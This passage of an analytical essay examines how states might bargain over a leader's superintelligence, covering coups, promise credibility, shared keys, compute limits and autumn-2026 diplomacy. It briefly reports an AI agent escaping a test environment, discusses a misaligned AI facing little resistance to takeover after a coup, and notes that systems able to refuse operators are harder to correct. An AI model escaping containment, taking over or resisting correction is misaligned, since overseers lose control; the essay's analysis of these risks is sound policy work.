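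A coup may also be hard to identify. In a disputed election, both sides may claim to be defending the constitution, and a system trained to refuse the illegitimate side would have to decide which side that was. The developer that wrote its rules would then have a kind of veto over the government. A government might reasonably refuse to rely on such a system, especially if it suspected that the rules protected the developer.

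Some safeguards also weaken others. Capabilities are easier to steal when several bodies share them, and an AI system that can refuse its operators may be harder to correct if its judgment is wrong. Strongly protecting the developer from government seizure could make a coup by its executives easier, while giving the government strong powers of seizure could help a president who wanted to rule alone. Courts and legislators would need access to the system's logs and advice on what it could do, or they would have to rely on one side's account of the other.

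A coup could also lead to an AI takeover. The plotters would have to trust the AI with their most sensitive work, and they could not have many people monitor it without risking exposure. If the AI were misaligned, it would face little resistance once the plotters had removed everyone else who could stop it.

### How the contest looks from abroad

A foreign government may not know who controls the leader's system. Threatening the host state with retaliation won't deter a company that the state can't restrain. If the foreign government threatens the company's data centres instead, the host state may treat an attack on them as an attack on itself. Uncertainty about who is in control also makes bargaining harder. Suppose a laggard thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the host government controls the system. It expects a promise of restraint to hold with 90 percent probability if the government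 is in control and 20 percent if the company is, which makes the promise 62 percent likely to hold overall. In the first stag hunt, each side needed more than 75 percent confidence in the other's restraint, so the laggard wouldn't hold back, though it would have if it had been sure the government was in control.

The June order showed foreign governments that Washington could make a leading company withdraw its best models within hours. Woodward and Rogoyski consider the order from the position of American allies, whose businesses and agencies lost access without warning. Two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier AI, and Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that everyone else uses the best models only by permission. A rival could be somewhat reassured by Washington's control over releases, but would learn nothing from it about systems the company had never released.

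Foreign officials may also lose the ability to examine models themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable before its release, but Conner says it is unclear whether the secret American framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, other states will have to rely more on what the US government tells them.

Nationalisation would give rivals one government to deter and bargain with. But *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* warns that other states may expect a national project to use its AI against them. A sudden seizure could look like preparation for war, particularly if the state also stopped the company's foreign sales. A laggard might also see the seizure as its best chance to attack, because the company and the government might both be unable to use the system for defence while they were fighting over it.

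## Promises, shared control and agreements with a dominant leader

A laggard that knew exactly who controlled the leader's system would still need a reason to believe that party's promises. A decisive strategic advantage would remove the usual penalties for breaking an agreement, so the leader might not keep a promise it had made sincerely when it was weak.

Strong states sometimes break agreements even without such an advantage. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The United States withdrew three years later and reimposed the sanctions, although inspectors had found that Iran was complying. Iran responded by enriching more uranium than the deal allowed. A laggard facing a leader with superintelligence might have no comparable way to respond.

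Some commitments might still hold after the leader becomes dominant. The leader could give something away beforehand, build an AI system that it couldn't easily use to break the promise, or depend on people at home who would refuse to help it cheat.

### The share that would keep the peace

In the earlier example of a laggard's attack, with a war that lowers each side's payoff by 2, attacking is worth 3 to the laggard and waiting is worth at most 1 + 9*s*, where *s* is its share of every later period. A credible promise must therefore guarantee the laggard a share of at least about 22 percent to make waiting as good as attacking.

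Now let *p* be the probability that the leader keeps its promise, and suppose a broken promise leaves the laggard with nothing after the first period. Waiting is then worth 1 + 9*ps*, and the share the leader must promise rises to 2/(9*p*).

| Chance that the leader keeps its promise | Share it must promise | What an honest leader keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 22 percent | 7 |
| 75 percent | 30 percent | 6.3 |
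| 50 percent | 44 percent | 5 |
| 33 percent | 67 percent | 3 |
| 25 percent | 89 percent | 1 |

Each side has an even chance of winning, so war is worth 3 to the leader as well. An honest leader would therefore rather fight than promise the laggard more than 67 percent. Peace then fails if the laggard thinks the promise has less than a one-in-three chance of holding, even if the leader intends to keep it. A leader that means to cheat can offer any share, so a generous offer might make the laggard more suspicious.

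A promise can also break later. If it has a 10 percent chance of breaking in each later period, and stays broken once it does, the laggard needs 47 percent. If the chance is 20 percent, the laggard needs 78 percent.

When *p* is 50 percent, an honest leader keeps 5, but it would keep 7 if the laggard were certain of its honesty, so it should be willing to give up as much as 2 for a device that guarantees its promise. Even a partial guarantee helps. Suppose the laggard holds assets that secure it 15 percent of the future whatever the leader does. If *p* is 25 percent, the leader needs to promise only another 29 percent, for a total of 44 percent instead of 89.

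### Signing before anyone knows who will lead

Countries are most likely to agree to share the gains while each thinks it might lose the race. Suppose the gains are worth 10 units, and two countries can agree that whoever builds superintelligence first will keep 7 and give the other 3. Without the agreement, the winner keeps all 10. If each extra unit matters less to a country than the one before, it might value an amount *x* at √*x*. A country with a 60 percent chance of winning then values the agreement at 0.6√7 + 0.4√3, or 2.28, and values going without it at 0.6√10, or 1.90, so it signs. It would refuse if it thought its chance of winning was above 77 percent.

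An alliance could hold the leader to the bargain for a while if its members supplied things the leader needed, such as chips, electricity or engineers. They could ask for seats on the project's board and for their own staff in its data centres. But the leader might expel the staff as soon as it could make its own chips. Allies would be safer with chips on their own territory and working copies of the AI system, though each copy would be one more that thieves could steal or people could lose control of.

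In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller suggests that a multinational project could also reassure China while excluding it, if America's allies seemed likely to moderate American behaviour. But Beijing could equally conclude that it faced a stronger enemy. Countries choosing an alliance would also have a difficult decision, since they would have to join early without knowing who will win or wait and accept whatever terms the likely winner offers.

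The leader could also transfer wealth early. Taking back factories and power stations on the laggard's territory would be much harder than breaking a promise. But if the leader's economy kept growing faster, even a transfer that made the two sides equal on the day of signing would soon look trivial. In the earlier example of two economies that start equal, the slower one has less than 4 percent of their combined output after five years.

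Shares in the leading company would rise in value as the company grew, but they are legal claims that the host state could cancel. If the leader transferred its production methods, the laggard would grow on its own, which a leader trying to preserve its advantage would most want to avoid.

### Shared keys and limits on computing

Under joint control, the leader couldn't use its system without another state's consent. The locks on some nuclear weapons are a small-scale model, since they stop anyone without the right code from arming the weapon. For a superintelligence, the parties could encrypt the weights and divide the key between them.

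A simple way to divide a key uses a straight line. If the key is 7 and another number, chosen at random, is 5, the line 7 + 5*x* passes through 12 when *x* is 1, 17 when *x* is 2 and 22 when *x* is 3. Each of three states receives one of these values. Any two states together can draw the line and read off the key where *x* is 0, while a single value is compatible with every possible key. Real schemes do the same with very large numbers.

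Dividing the key controls only the encrypted copy, and the leader might have kept another one. The Soviet Union had a similar worry about the Baruch Plan, under which the Americans would have kept their bombs at first. Once the states had unlocked the system to run it, the operators could also copy it from the computer's memory, and the country hosting the data centre could send in soldiers. A veto can also be dangerous if the system is needed urgently, for example to stop an epidemic, and one partner holds out for a better deal.

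Limits on computing power are easier to check. Inspectors could count chips, track new shipments and compare a site's electricity use with what its owner had declared. Like a loss of chip supplies, a limit would slow the leader but leave it with the system it already had. The inspectors' list of sites would also help anyone planning to bomb them.

Better software would also weaken a fixed limit on chips. If automated research doubled effective computing power every two months, the parties would have to halve the number of chips just as often to keep effective computing power constant. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a member of METR who says that much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

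### Systems that refuse and officials who mean it

A leader could train its superintelligence to refuse to help disempower other states. If officials later changed their minds, they would have to retrain the system or build another, so the promise would last at least as long as that took. A company with a superintelligence to help it might need only weeks.

The laggard would also have to know that the refusal was real. Its experts could examine the training and test the finished system, then record a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file. Inspectors could later use the fingerprint to confirm that a data centre was running the same system, but not that the leader had no other system elsewhere.

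It is also hard to define what the system should refuse. A naval blockade would presumably count as disempowerment, but it is less clear whether the leader's companies would be disempowering another country if they ruined its industries by selling better products, as they might. Because a system that can refuse orders is harder to correct, a laggard that demands stronger refusals could also increase the risk of an AI takeover.

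A laggard could use AI-aided lie detection to check whether the officials making a promise meant to keep it, though this wouldn't bind the leader. Existing lie detectors are far too unreliable for that. Suppose a future one is right 90 percent of the time, and half the officials who make such promises are sincere. The laggard could then be 90 percent sure that officials who pass are sincere. But if there is a 10 percent chance each year that someone less committed takes office, the chance that the promise still holds after ten years is only about 31 percent.

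Neither side would trust a detector that the other had built. The laggard might also dislike being questioned in return, because the leader could learn that the laggard would settle for 22 percent.

Lasting enforcement might have to come from people inside the leading state. Its courts could uphold foreign shareholders' rights, its legislators could refuse money for a project that broke a treaty, and its engineers could report violations. This protection, like protection against a coup at home, depends on the leader still needing those people. Even if it does, soldiers and judges who would refuse to help a president seize power might be willing to help their country gain at a foreign rival's expense.

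### Accepting, negotiating or threatening

A state that expects a rival to deploy a very powerful system within a year or two can accept the deployment, seek an agreement before it happens, or threaten to stop it. If the rival already has superintelligence, the same choices apply to its first large-scale use in the economy or the armed forces. The best response depends largely on how much power the lagging state still has and how much time is left.

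| Response | When it makes most sense | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The laggard can't resist, or expects to keep a tolerable share anyway | The leader deploys the system without outside checks and decides its purposes alone |
| Agree beforehand | There is time to negotiate, both sides can check compliance, and the laggard still has something to trade | The leader uses the talks to gain time, or cheats later |
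| Threaten | The leader is still vulnerable and the laggard can escalate gradually | A sanction or an act of sabotage leads to war, or only delays the system |

Great powers have occasionally accepted a large loss of relative power. Britain let the United States overtake it in the twentieth century, and the Soviet Union broke up without a major war. But the British trusted the Americans far more than the United States and China trust each other, and the Soviet Union collapsed mainly from within. Small countries without nuclear weapons would probably accept the leader's superintelligence because they would have no alternative.

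An agreement before deployment would need to cover how a system is used as well as whether it is safe. Nearly every government would support a rule against deploying a system that nobody could control, but they would find it harder to agree on what a controllable system should do. Few would object to medical research or clean energy, but research in fundamental physics could lead to weapons, and even a system for deflecting asteroids could have military uses. A leader that wanted to prevent global catastrophes might propose worldwide surveillance, which other states would consider catastrophic in itself.

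Threats and agreements can work together. Sanctions helped bring Iran to the negotiations that produced the 2015 deal, and the deal on offer gave it a reason to keep negotiating. During the interval, a laggard would have to begin negotiating early, because its threats would lose force as the leader dispersed its system and built defences. Coercion would also be more dangerous than it was against Iran, since the target would be the strongest party and might retaliate with abilities nobody had seen before.

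### Mutual restraint

Mazarr proposes a strategy he calls "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China combine a promise not to attack each other's AI with measures that don't depend on trust. Each country would gather better intelligence on the other's progress, keep investing so that it didn't fall decisively behind, and make its infrastructure and society harder to cripple. The two could also cooperate against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. He thinks the United States should use new AI capabilities with restraint, so that it doesn't seem intent on subjugating others.

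The proposal depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly. Mazarr expects many small steps, with large gains in some fields and small ones in others, and no single moment at which one country could impose its will. He also expects many advantages to take years to have practical effects, because scientists would have to confirm discoveries and factories produce goods. He accepts that leaders might act differently if they faced strategic defeat at a single threshold.

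Between superintelligence and a takeover, one side would by definition have passed such a threshold in ability, even if not yet in power. Mazarr could still be right that the practical effects would be slow, which would give both sides time to use the measures he recommends. His advice to stay level would no longer apply, because the side that was behind could follow it only by racing to catch up.

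A mutual promise not to attack would also favor the leader. In the bargaining example, the laggard would give up an attack worth 3 and receive no assurance about its later share. The leader would give up an option that it might not need for some time and could take back later. The laggard would have better reason to sign if the leader also offered a transfer of wealth or joint control. Resilience is the most reliable part of the proposal because it would protect the laggard even if the leader lied.

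### The "dead zone" and the cartel

Vaynman and Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubt that states can limit AI through ordinary arms control. They place AI in a "dead zone", where the military and civilian versions of a technology look alike and both are spread throughout the economy. Inspectors would have to examine algorithms, training data and how a country uses them, which would reveal its military and commercial secrets. Nuclear inspections are more tolerable because a visit to a power reactor reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals to copy the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI.

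One proposal is for a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to recognise. Its members might require military systems to carry cryptographic watermarks, run on special chips or isolated networks, and make decisions in ways people could follow. Countries outside the cartel would have to adopt the same standards to buy advanced military AI from its members.

Long-range missiles and space rockets show how policy can create such a distinction. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed the two in similar ways. By the 1970s they were putting missiles in hardened underground silos so they could survive an attack, while space agencies kept large liquid-fuelled rockets above ground to lift heavier loads. The difference was easy to see, although nobody had introduced it for arms control.

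Vaynman and Volpe think companies would join for commercial reasons. American chemical manufacturers supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets might have cost them $600 million a year. AI companies might similarly want access to military customers and a say in rules that governments would write anyway.

Cheaters could leave the watermark off. A more serious problem for general-purpose systems is that a superintelligence in an ordinary commercial data centre could design weapons without being built into one, and marking the finished drones would not address that. The two-tier rules could also push excluded countries to build their own systems. The argument about secrets is weaker for limits on chips and electricity than for rules about what a model may do, because inspectors can measure chips and electricity without reading anyone's algorithms.

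Vaynman and Volpe set two conditions for their cartel. The first state to reach AGI must not gain a massive advantage that it could use to eliminate its adversaries, and nobody must be able to keep a valuable lead secret for long. They expect the major powers to reach important milestones at nearly the same time. A leader with a long or hidden lead in superintelligence would break these conditions and would have little reason to join a cartel of equals.

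The idea might become useful again if a second state soon built superintelligence. Laggards could also adapt it by forming a cartel of their own and withholding chips, materials and markets until the leader offered them all a share. The leader could try to break the cartel by making one member a better offer.

One of their historical examples supports signing an agreement early. Iran's nuclear work was harder to hide because the country had already accepted inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Rules in place before anyone had superintelligence would likewise give inspectors a record of normal activity to compare with later activity.

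### Diplomacy in the autumn of 2026

Governments have begun to talk but have agreed on very little. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), they also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications. Analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating, though the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

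The American announcement calls this the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but the name sounds more specific than it is. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that President Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology. The Chinese version refers only to AI.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep them under human oversight (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). By then, more than seven weeks had passed since the summit, which is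 quick for diplomacy but could be a large part of a leader's head start.

A working channel could still be valuable in the interval. A leader losing control of its system could ask others to disconnect the system from their networks, and a laggard could explain that a fire at a data centre was an accident. The leader would have much less reason to use the channel to announce that it had superintelligence.

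Companies have proposed more ambitious limits. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Unlike most proposals, this one would still apply after somebody had built superintelligence. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. The writer Stephen Downes thinks OpenAI's principles amount to having no limits.

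OpenAI offers some evidence that a developer can restrain itself. It says it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September, "at a real competitive cost", because an agent had escaped from a test environment. But a temporary pause after an accident shows much less restraint than a dominant leader would show by giving up power for its rivals' sake.

The proposed measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text before developers train it further for particular tasks. If a model typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. Better models have lower scores. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and that each laboratory not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set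 milestone. He published OpenAI's scores, even though they would show competitors more clearly where the company stood.

Anthropic's chief scientist replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's scores in return and offered to work on shared measures, with the aim of preventing AI from improving itself without human oversight. But he warned that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, because it ignores the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. He added that perplexity is easy to game, and that limiting it would push developers to do more of that later training.

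Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved about 52 percent as fast as the best ones, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If the result also held for the leading companies, a year under a fixed limit would still bring about six months of progress. Ivanov is unsure that the result would hold, particularly once developers had to put all their effort into the methods the limit still allowed.

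| Effort | What it would bind | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| The US-China dialogue and incident channel | The two governments, to talk and to exchange warnings | The governments themselves, with no announced penalty |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Developers, to stop at each threshold until they can show adequate safeguards | Nobody named |
| Kaplan's offer to develop shared measures | Nobody until developers agree on terms | Nobody until then |

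A common limit would stop the leader first and let the laggards catch up to the same score. This would appeal to the laggards and might prevent an attack. But the leader would give up part of its lead, and without outside inspectors the laggards would have to trust its claim that it had stopped. The limit also would not restrict what the leader did with the superintelligence it already had.
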